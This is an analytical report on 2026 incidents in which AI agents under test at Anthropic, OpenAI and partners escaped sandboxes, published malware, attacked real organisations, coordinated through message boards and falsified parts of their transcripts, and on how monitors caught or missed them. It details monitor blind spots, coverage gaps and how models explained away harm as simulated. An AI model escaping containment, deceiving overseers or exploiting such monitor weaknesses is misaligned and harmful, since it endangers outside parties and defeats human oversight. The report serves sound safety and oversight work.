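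The phrase about severity does not rule out less serious cases. On 31 August, Anthropic described a separate scan in which automated monitors checked recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. The monitors found no agent that had broken through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but they found various misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. The scan covered internal tests, whereas all four known incidents happened in a partner's environment.

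A search for internet access also could not find warning signs in training tasks that used mock websites. Anthropic looked for these separately. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and excused them on the grounds that the site was simulated. For example, it guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other accounts' passwords. The sites were simulated, so nobody was harmed, but Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when it published malware on the real PyPI.

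Anthropic's routine monitoring of training had led it to fix or remove many of the faulty tasks behind this behaviour. But it had not closely tracked the model's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence until it investigated the incidents.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside investigators faced the same selection problem at OpenAI. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research reached an agreement with the company on 29 July and planned to spend two days there. OpenAI invited them back twice, and by 16 August they had spent six days on site. They had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

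OpenAI defined the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and it agreed with METR on seven questions about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test. The scope excluded the agents' earlier use of message boards in training and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs. METR did not examine whether agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

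For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. This is a sensible way to find agents that broke in, but it can miss those that organised the work. METR's staff kept seeing the term "PHASEONE" and thought it was a stage of one of the agents' projects. During their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

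By then OpenAI had given them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a search for the main message board's location. They already had some of these. To check how complete the set was, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% because many had gaps.

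This is a better test than rereading the transcripts, because the board was a separate record of the same events. Anthropic could do something similar wherever it has network logs, by checking that each outgoing connection belongs to a transcript in its pool. However, METR's sample could not reveal messages that had never been on the main board, and some agents also communicated through other boards and outside services.

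METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. It could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, but it spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the reviewers used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them, though this model had taken part in the attack. The AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR found that they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, much as Anthropic's monitor had accepted Mythos 5's account of its surroundings. METR could not rule out that the AI readers had lied.

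In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls or results. All the cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would be harder to detect. Anyone reviewing the record weeks later needs a copy that the agent could not change.

### What METR accepted in return for access

The obvious objection to these terms is that OpenAI, the subject of the investigation, decided what period it covered. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access around 26 May, six weeks before the earliest period from which METR read more than a few transcripts. METR's report is strong evidence of what the agents did in July, but it contains no evidence of why OpenAI's staff took so long to stop them.

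OpenAI's own report was supposed to fill that gap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was much more impressed by the outside investigation than by OpenAI's report, which he thought lacked self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. He was criticizing the report rather than METR's terms, but those terms kept METR from investigating the questions he thought OpenAI had failed to answer. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

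OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report contained more than a hundred. It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR kept the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and says OpenAI redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

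METR explains in a footnote that it depends on good working relationships with developers and does not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about serious incidents. It was aware that a harsh report might make other companies less willing to invite outsiders, and it admits that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.

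The admission is unusually frank. No law required OpenAI to give METR access, so without some accommodation there might have been no outside investigation. OpenAI also expanded the access after METR pointed out gaps in its data. But an investigator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, and readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been more critical. This matters less for a count of messages than it would for a judgement about whether a manager ignored a warning. If METR had been allowed to study OpenAI's decisions, it would have needed stricter terms.

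### OpenAI's count keeps rising

Meanwhile, OpenAI was searching months of its own logs. Around 1 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had found more cases in which agents left their sandboxes during tests. One person familiar with the review said that the cases were all limited, and that there was no evidence so far of agents leaving the company's network.

But by mid-September OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents of undesirable behaviour by its agents, according to a person briefed on the matter quoted in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). The number was still rising when the article appeared on 25 September, and OpenAI said the review would take months.

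Much of the evidence came from outside OpenAI. Seetharaman and colleagues counted more than 15 incidents that had become public since July through OpenAI, outside researchers or, in one case, the Australian prime minister. The prime minister said that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it on 10 September by email to a general government inbox. Australia therefore learned of the break-in 72 to 101 days after it happened and at least ten days after OpenAI did.

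Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, linked OpenAI's agents to other activity, including a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website. Outside researchers can help check a company's log search by examining the traces that agents leave on other people's websites. If they keep finding incidents the company has not reported, either its search is missing some or it is slow to disclose them.

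Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged the staff investigating the Hugging Face attack from extending their work to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. Two people familiar with the investigation described it as locked down and shaped by lawyers. Keeping the first investigation narrow would have been reasonable if another team had pursued the remaining leads immediately, but it is not clear from the published accounts whether one did.

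The Next Web points out that a company's duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident, and that Anthropic's search showed how expensive it can be to find out. This gives companies an incentive to search less, since one that searches 481 million transcripts may have to report whatever it finds.

The total also depends on what a company counts as an incident. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The agents had access to the images because the company uses anonymised user data in training. A search for break-ins might miss a leak like this. OpenAI declined to say when the images were posted, so outsiders cannot tell how long the leak went unnoticed.

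On 1 October the company said it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). One incident can affect many organisations, so this does not mean that the number of incidents had quadrupled in two weeks. California's November complaint cited more than 80 losses of control, a figure that may be based on yet another definition.

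Seetharaman and colleagues report that Google and Meta also found misbehaviour by their agents after the attack on Hugging Face prompted them to search. Both had cases in Irregular's tests, but the article omits how many runs each company searched and what methods it used, so we cannot tell whether they had fewer incidents than OpenAI or searched less thoroughly.

METR also searched its own evaluations for agents hacking third parties. On 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of this and promised a more detailed update. Anthropic's experience in July is a reason to treat this result as provisional.

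### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would independently investigate all four of its incidents. The terms are broader than those at OpenAI because METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

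The eight weeks ended on 4 November if they began with the announcement. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, so there is still no independent account of how Anthropic monitored these tests or divided the work with Irregular.

METR published two other assessments of Anthropic that autumn, on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions, and they expected different terms in future. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the investigators had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information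 that could help other AI developers move faster.

That reason would be harder to apply to the incidents, because a record of who tested an internet connection, or who was supposed to read the logs, would hardly help a competitor build a better model.

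## What live monitors catch and miss, as tested after the incidents

After the incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI ran monitors over records of the runs that had gone wrong to find out which monitors would have raised an alarm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the more detailed results, which cover three incidents: the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, Opus 4.7's attack on a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and the internal research model's break-in.

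Anthropic tested the blocking monitors it had built in August and the cyber classifiers from its released models. It also tested the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which approves or refuses an agent's actions in place of the user, and part of its offline monitoring, in which a Claude model reads transcripts afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
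| New blocking monitors | Caught, share not given | Caught, share not given | Caught, share not given |
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, share of actions refused | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, share of actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Caught, share not given |
| Offline monitor without the model's reasoning | About 50% | Not given | No flags |

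The results vary so much largely because the monitors read different records under different instructions. Many monitoring techniques are also new, with limits that researchers do not yet understand well, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

### Network rules

Anthropic's tests do not include the simplest live monitor, a network rule. Such a rule checks which addresses a machine contacts, when, and how much data it moves. It is most useful in a test that should be offline, because any connection to a public address then means something has gone wrong, and nobody has to judge whether it was part of an attack.

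In Irregular's tests, a rule like this could have fired hours before Mythos 5 published its package, but only minutes before Opus 4.7 downloaded users' addresses.

The alarm rule should not be based on the sandbox's configuration. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the machines were offline, but the settings left a connection open. An alarm rule generated automatically from those settings would have listed that connection as permitted.

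Network rules catch much less when agents have permission to connect. AISI's alert depended on an agent using Tor, while the GitHub traffic that carried the malicious code looked routine. OpenAI's agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could reach it through a shared package server. Monitoring only the agents' containers would have shown requests to a server they were supposed to use. OpenAI has since concluded that it must also watch for indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links.

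Alarms for unusual volumes of data are another option, but they are better suited to large thefts than to what Opus 4.7 did. The model counted 433 users in the real company's records. At 25 characters each, their email addresses would total about 11 kilobytes, less than many web pages.

### Classifiers on prompts and tool calls

A classifier that reads prompts and tool calls can detect what an agent is trying to do, which a network log usually can't show. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, but they would have done so because the tests involved hacking, long before anything went wrong. All the versions tested triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), while reading the system prompt and the instructions.

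Anthropic therefore also scored the models' actions alone. The classifiers flagged over 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. One flagged turn is enough to end a session. If each turn has an independent 40% chance of being flagged, a run has a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of getting through its first ten turns. The same filter would have ended nearly all of the runs that stayed within scope, so Anthropic doesn't use it in hacking tests.

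OpenAI's main evidence is that its production safeguards would have flagged the July agents' output as unsafe. This evidence has the same weakness, because it doesn't show that the safeguards could have distinguished the agents attacking Hugging Face from those attacking their assigned targets.

Auto mode is closer to what a hacking test needs. Its classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless an explicit rule already allows it. If the classifier refuses, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action.

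How soon would that question have appeared? If the classifier refuses a share p of actions and the refusals fall at random, the average number of actions before three refusals in a row is

(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) · p³)

This gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7, and 3,100 for the internal research model, which stopped on its own after about 1,240. Refusals tend to come in clusters, so the real figures would differ, probably most for the research model. Still, a person would very likely have heard about the first two runs early on and might never have heard about the third. In an unattended test, someone would also have to arrange for the question to go to on-call staff.

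Anthropic replayed a limited number of runs from the point of a refusal to see what the models would do next. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and ran into further refusals. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to looking around. The research model rarely continued its attack after a refusal, so it might have been the easiest of the three to stop if the classifier had refused more often.

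Anthropic suspects that auto mode did badly on the research model's run because the run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the classifier is instructed not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. That exemption makes sense for a user practising on a training site, but in these tests it seems to have allowed a kind of activity without specifying the machines on which it was allowed.

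OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called auto-review. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI has not said how many runs it tried or how often auto-review flagged harmless actions. Auto-review checks only tool calls that need elevated permissions. The agents built their message board with access OpenAI had given them, so auto-review may have had nothing to check at that stage.

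### Monitors that read the reasoning

Developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another's actions and reasoning, alongside ordinary network monitoring, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A tool call that downloads a file looks the same whatever the file is for, but the agent may have just written the purpose in its reasoning.

The case for reading an agent's reasoning is fairly strong. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several developers, AISI and other organisations, recommended investing in the method, while accepting that it would miss some misbehaviour and might stop working as models change. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a weak monitor caught more, and gained more from extra computing time, when it could read a strong agent's reasoning.

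Mythos 5's run is the main evidence of what monitors miss. The offline monitor that Anthropic tested is a prompted copy of Claude Opus 4.8, followed by a second filter. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but it is also supposed to catch unusually reckless actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic gave the same monitor only the user turns, tool calls and results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

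The research model's run suggests that monitors should not ignore the reasoning. The monitor caught that incident only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the tool calls and their results. Anthropic thinks the harm may have been hard to see in the rest of the transcript.

Neither version of the monitor would have caught all three incidents, but the two together would have. One copy could read everything while another read only the actions, with an alert if either flagged a problem. This would take more computing, and false alarms could rise to the sum of the two copies' totals. That seems acceptable in the most dangerous tests. The two copies are still the same model, though, so they may miss the same kinds of problems, and three transcripts are too few to reveal this.

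Reading agents' reasoning may also become less useful over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from AISI's tests in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI had expected.

### Monitors that compare runs

The monitors above evaluate one run at a time. A monitor can also compare runs and look for links between them, such as several agents writing to the same place or contacting the same unexpected address. It can use tool calls or the logs of shared services, and it does not need to analyze any single action in much depth.

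OpenAI's July incident shows how reviewing runs one at a time can miss coordination between agents. METR found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to produce information for the others. A reviewer who saw only one such run might think the agent was confused or had simply failed. METR also sampled 30 agents' runs at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to one coordinating agent. A reviewer reading any one of those nine transcripts could have seen an odd instruction without learning that hundreds of agents were working together.

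An alarm that compared runs and went off once 50 supposedly separate ones were exchanging messages would have given OpenAI about two days' warning of the break-in. The monitor would have had to look for agents leaving things for one another on the package server and ignore ordinary downloads, since every agent was supposed to fetch packages there.

Comparing runs at AISI could have shown that the same GitHub account appeared in separate runs. At Irregular, four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, as did other developers' models. Each developer could see only its own models' runs, so only Irregular could have noticed the pattern across customers.

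Comparing runs works less well against an agent that acts alone. Mythos 5 and the research model each misbehaved in a single run, without contacting any other agent. A monitor might still have flagged that run as different from the rest, since few agents in an offline test scan 9,000 addresses. But it might also flag inventive solutions, which are unusual too and are part of what the test is meant to find. Neither company's published tests include a monitor that compares runs, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate are unknown.

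### What a test on known incidents can show

Anthropic's new blocking monitors had the best results. In August Anthropic described a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. If so, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the new monitors catch the behaviour seen in the incidents "reliably".

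The monitors probably do catch unexpected internet access. However, Anthropic built them after reading these transcripts, which all involved that fault, so their success on these cases is unsurprising. The result confirms that the monitors work as designed, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle the next incident, which may not involve the internet. Anthropic has not published the share of actions the monitors flagged.

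The result for auto mode is more informative because Anthropic did not build it for this kind of failure. Anthropic does intend the offline monitor to catch reckless actions like these, but it missed one of the three incidents. The sample is tiny, so if auto mode catches two of three incidents, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate is 9% to 99%. These figures exclude the January incident with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic did not study in the same depth.

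OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have paged staff before the break-in, but this claim also rests on an incident the company already understood. In a better test, outsiders would plant new kinds of breach among ordinary runs without telling the people who run the monitor.

Planting breaches among ordinary runs matters because every transcript in Anthropic's comparison contained one, so a monitor that flagged every action would have scored perfectly. A developer also has to test the monitor on thousands of runs in which nothing went wrong, to find out whether it raises more false alarms than staff can handle.

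### False alarms when the assignment is an attack

False alarms are a worse problem in hacking tests than almost anywhere else, because the models are supposed to carry out attacks. Irregular says existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of these attacks, so real breaches are hard to find among them. The logs are also too large for people to review unaided, and models try many different and sometimes unexpected things.

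The incidents were also rare, at fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations. Let b be the share of runs that contain a breach, r the share of those runs that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are true is then

r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs with one breach, it raises an average of 0.9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about one alert in 110 is true. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless runs, roughly half of its alerts are true.

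The next table compares the same monitor across three sets of tests. Irregular's figure is an upper limit on the number of breaches, so true alerts could be even rarer in that set.

| Tests | Runs with a breach | True alerts if 1% of harmless runs are flagged | True alerts if 0.01% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's advanced simulations | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| Anthropic's July search | 6 in 141,006 | 0.4% | 28% |
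| AISI's cyber ranges | 10 in 122 | 89% | 99.9% |

A monitor that would have been nearly useless at Irregular could have worked very well at AISI, where breaches were common. Developers therefore can't judge a monitor by its error rates alone, or assume that it will work in the next test because it worked in the last. A monitor's alerts also become less reliable as agents get safer. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that using Codex's production software and system prompt cut the agents' propensity to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its baseline. With breaches that rare, a monitor would raise many more false alarms for each real breach.

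Even a 1% false-alarm rate is hard to achieve in long runs. To flag no more than 1% of harmless runs, a monitor that checks 1,800 actions separately and makes independent mistakes can wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 180,000. For 0.01% of runs, the limit is about one in 18 million. In practice, mistakes cluster in certain runs, which loosens the requirement, but the cyber classifiers flagged over 40% of turns, many of them legitimate.

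The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. If a person spends half an hour on each alert, the 101 alerts from 10,000 runs take about 50 hours, and Irregular usually has only two or three days for a whole set of tests. People who find nothing wrong a hundred times in a row may start to dismiss correct alerts, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did with its training environments.

If the monitor ends every run it flags, a 1% false-alarm rate means the tester loses one run in a hundred. That is a small loss, and ending runs automatically protects outsiders without waiting for human review. But the monitor will tend to stop the most inventive agents, which the tester most wants to measure, so the test may make the model look less capable than it is. Testers could have people review the stopped runs later, since the danger has already passed, and restart the harmless ones.

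### Giving the monitor the task scope

Irregular argues that monitors must account for the design of each test. The most useful part is the task scope, which lets a monitor check whether an attack targets a permitted machine.

In Opus 4.7's run, the model attacked its assigned target for about 1,800 actions and then turned to the real company. A general classifier would have raised alerts throughout, while a monitor with the list of permitted addresses would have raised them only when the model turned to the real company. If this kind of check removed 99 of every 100 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1% would fall to 0.01%. At Irregular's breach rate, the number of alerts in 10,000 runs would drop from about 101 to about 2, which would take about an hour to review at half an hour each.

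The scope might also help a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's theory that the public package registry was simulated. That theory would not have mattered if the monitor's instructions had said that the registry was out of bounds whether or not it looked real. Anthropic's published results don't include a test of such instructions, and a monitor can misapply them just as an agent can. Even so, checking whether an address is on a list is easier than judging whether the agent is on the real internet.

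The scope needs to cover what an agent may do at each address as well as which addresses it may contact. OpenAI's agents had permission to contact the package server but not to take it over, and AISI's agents had permission to download from GitHub, but nobody had thought through what they might upload. Someone also has to check the scope before the test begins, because a monitor relying on it would repeat any mistakes like those in AISI's prompts.

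### Records outside the agent's reach

Most of these monitors depend on accurate transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the OpenAI incident were false in places, though all the cases it saw were small.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, but an unaltered log can still contain an entry that was false when it was written. OpenAI adds that the agents were very open about their deception in their reasoning, and that there was little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. For now, the reasoning can therefore serve as a check on the tool calls, but it would be unwise to rely on this because it works only as long as agents write down what they are doing.

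AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. This should help with the errors that METR's AI readers made, such as overlooking data. But better tools for reading transcripts don't solve the problem of inaccurate transcripts, because an interpretation can match the transcript and still be wrong.

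Network logs provide separate evidence because the agent does not write them. When a machine contacts an outside server, a firewall that the agent can't control records the connection, even if the transcript doesn't mention it. A monitor can compare the log with the transcript during the run and raise an alarm when no tool call plausibly explains a connection. The match has to be loose, since installing one software package may open dozens of connections. The comparison also can't show what an agent did over an encrypted connection that it had permission to use.

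Logs deserve this trust only if they are well out of the agents' reach. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full control of a machine that hosted the package server and read credentials for the security tool's own sensors. A log kept on that machine, or protected by those credentials, would have been only slightly safer than the transcript. Sending each entry immediately to a separate system, where nobody in the test environment can edit or delete it, would give investigators a record they could still use weeks later. They could then tell an outside company that an agent had connected to its servers, even if the transcript was false or missing.

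## New monitoring rules since August 2026 and the dispute over internet access

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI, AISI and Irregular changed how they run tests. They agree that somebody should notice a breach while the agent is still working, but their new rules cover different test stages. They also disagree about when an agent under test should be able to use the real internet.

| Organisation | Training | Developer's own tests | Tests by an outside evaluator | Internal use |
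|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Modified blocking monitor in higher-risk tasks | Blocking monitor in hacking tests; since October, no live internet in any internal test | Practices for partners, including live monitoring | Offline monitoring of most agent use |
| OpenAI | Reasoning monitors on stronger models that use tools | Same as in training | Unclear | Reasoning monitors on coding agents and on all tool use by the strongest models |
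| AISI | Not applicable | Not applicable | Monitors built for the test; internet access only with a justification | Not applicable |
| Irregular | Not applicable | Not applicable | Shared documentation, checks before each run, more manual review | Not applicable |

### Anthropic's blocking monitor

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It concluded that it needed several layers of defence instead of relying mainly on the configuration of the test environment.

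One of these layers is its new blocking monitor, a classifier that stops a suspicious tool call, ends the task and alerts a human. The first two steps are automatic, so they work even when no one is available to respond.

Ending the task at the first flag can prevent much more harm than only refusing the flagged action. Suppose an agent needs five out-of-scope actions to do serious harm, and the monitor catches each with a probability of 50%. If the monitor only refuses the actions it catches, the agent can keep trying until it has completed all five. If the first flag ends the run, the agent completes all five with a probability of about 3% (0.5^5), assuming the monitor's misses are independent. A mediocre monitor can therefore protect well against a long attack, though it still misses half of attacks that need only one action.

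Anthropic has also moved its riskiest hacking tests to stronger sandboxes. It uses unreleased models to try to break out of these sandboxes so that staff can find and fix weak points.

### Why training needed a different version

Anthropic built a similar classifier for reinforcement learning and modified it to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The incentive arises because training reinforces behavior that earns a reward, and a run that the classifier ends early earns none.

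Suppose that a model solves a task legitimately with probability s, and that leaving the sandbox always earns the reward unless the monitor catches it, which happens with probability d. Leaving the sandbox then pays better whenever

1 − d > s

With s at 20% and d at 90%, leaving succeeds only 10% of the time, so training favours the legitimate approach. But if the model finds a variant that the monitor catches only half the time, that variant succeeds 50% of the time, so training with the monitor favours it over everything else and makes the model harder to catch.

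A developer could leave every flagged run out of the training data, so that the model learns nothing from being caught, but runs that the monitor missed would still earn rewards. On an impossible task, s is zero, so training would favor leaving the sandbox unless the monitor caught every attempt. The developer has to repair or remove the task.

Anthropic had already tried to repair its tasks. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model rewarded or punished for its written reasoning may learn to write something other than its actual reasoning, which is also why Anthropic modified the classifier.

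After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending either a manual review or an updated classifier.

For internal use, Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most of the agent activity it had previously left out. This monitoring still reviews an agent's actions after they happen. The company is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which would help with the old problem of one system monitoring a model while another does not.

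### OpenAI's thirty minutes

OpenAI's main new rule requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra-class models, the generation OpenAI was preparing in August, the rule applies whenever the model uses tools.

The new rule is better than the old one because it applies to a model during training, during testing and when engineers use it. However, someone must judge how capable a partly trained model is before anyone has tested it. OpenAI's longer-term goal of covering every workload that connects a model to tools would make that judgement unnecessary.

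OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets two separate thirty-minute limits. The first is a goal for notifying security and research staff after a monitor flags concerning activity. The second applies to the most severe alerts, such as those for violating a critical security boundary, which page staff at any hour. If the people paged cannot conclusively show within thirty minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

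On 19 July, OpenAI's staff stopped the first runs more than five and a half hours after an alert. Even if they had used up both limits in full, they would have paused the runs after one hour, about four and a half hours sooner. One agent would still make about 330 calls to the model in that hour at the pace GPT-5.5 kept up in ExploitGym. The limits also start only when the monitor detects something.

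The more important change concerns what staff must do when they are unsure. Under the new rule, the on-call staff who investigated the port sweep of 27 June would have had to pause the run, because the sweep really happened and they could hardly have dismissed the alert as a false positive. This assumes that OpenAI would have put a port sweep in its most severe category. If it had ranked the sweep lower, staff would have received a notification and might again have let the run continue.

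OpenAI is also centralising its incident response. The revised plan will set out when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. New tools will let responders halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and eventually wants severe alerts to shut runs down automatically.

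Its network rules have also become stricter. High-risk workloads can no longer access the internet, either directly or through another service. They can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web material for specific workflows. Other research work may fetch live pages through that service case by case. Separate controls at the sandbox and the cluster enforce these limits, so an agent that defeats one is still restricted by the other.

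OpenAI presents the monitoring requirement as a rule for its research workloads, so it is unclear whether the rule covers tests that outside evaluators run. OpenAI's servers handle the calls to the model in those tests, so it could apply its reasoning monitors there too, but it would need the evaluator's help to see the network traffic.

### How much of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible

Monitoring coverage was uneven just before these changes, according to an outside estimate. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise carried out from 21 July to 11 August by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research. The two had access to OpenAI's code and internal documentation, interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers, and estimated what fraction of internal agent activity the company monitored.

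OpenAI's internal Responses API lets programs send requests to a model. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) puts the share of this API's agent traffic that OpenAI's monitors were eligible to check at about 75% to 94%, counting only GPT-5.5 and models that match or exceed it. The estimate is quite uncertain and could be too high or too low. For internal Codex traffic, the share was 99.2%.

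So between 6% and 25% of the first class was outside the monitor's coverage, roughly 7 to 31 times the 0.8% for Codex traffic. This fits OpenAI's statement that it had concentrated on internal coding. The figures describe the system on and before 21 July, so they can't show whether the August rules closed the gap.

A monitor also cannot catch breaches outside the eligible traffic. If breaches were spread evenly over all traffic and the monitor caught 90% of those in eligible traffic, it would catch between 68% and 85% of the breaches in the first class. But breaches probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so a small unmonitored share of traffic could contain most of them. The July attack came entirely from evaluations that had no reasoning monitor.

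### What the evaluators changed

AISI now requires the people running a test to justify giving agents internet access. Its cyber ranges previously had open access by default, but Anthropic confirmed in October that this is no longer standard there. AISI is adding the finer network controls it already used in other evaluations, along with monitoring built for each evaluation that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. After the faulty prompts in July, it also checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

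If testers have to write a new justification for each test, somebody has to reconsider the risk for the model they are about to run. Testers may eventually just copy earlier justifications, but the old default didn't require a written justification.

AISI also announced an audit of its past evaluations for similar behaviour. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and the two organisations were still working out the review's scope in August.

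Irregular plans to document each test's set-up with the customer, which is the measure that most directly addresses the misunderstanding behind its incidents. It also wants to revalidate every test before each run, and has set up an internal team to challenge the firm's assumptions about containment.

Irregular promised an open white paper on best practices, including standards for internet access in pre-release tests. The paper is to include the company's own updated rules for internet access, which Irregular's post on the incidents only outlines.

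### One test under the new rules

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an evaluator an unreleased model with its cyber classifiers off. The evaluator has 72 hours to run a capture-the-flag task 5,000 times on a network of fictional companies. The developer and the evaluator both follow the practices Anthropic has asked its partners to commit to, as well as Irregular's and AISI's new rules.

| Step | What the rules require | What could still go unwatched |
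|---|---|---|
| Agree the set-up | Both sides document the environment, its assumptions and its parameters | Changes that nobody adds to the document |
| Verify isolation | The only outside connection leads to the model's own interface, and someone checks this before the evaluation begins | A path that opens after the check |
| Try the sandbox | The model looks for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access | Long trials, if the live monitor starts only with the scored runs |
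| Check the task | The evaluator confirms that the task is solvable | A target that fails halfway through a run |
| Write the prompt | The prompt lists the targets, permitted actions and network limits | Differences between the prompt and the monitor's instructions |
| Run the test | A monitor that knows the scope reads reasoning, actions and network traffic | Everything, if the monitor fails silently |
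| Respond | The monitor ends the exercise and alerts a human | The developer's side, if only the evaluator gets the alert |
| Report | The two sides share evidence under terms set beforehand | Runs the monitor passed, if nobody reads a sample |

Anthropic wants the configuration verified before every evaluation, but this evaluation consists of 5,000 runs over three days. If someone changes a network setting ten hours in, the evaluation could run with an open connection for the remaining 62 hours. A short automatic test at the start of each run would catch such a change with little overhead.

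In the escape trial, the evaluator asks a capable model to break out. Anthropic recommends doing this inside a second sandbox if possible, and telling the model to stop and report if it succeeds. The trial should ideally be long, since a model may find something in thousands of runs that it missed in ten. Supervisors will struggle to pay close attention for that long, so the live monitor should already be running.

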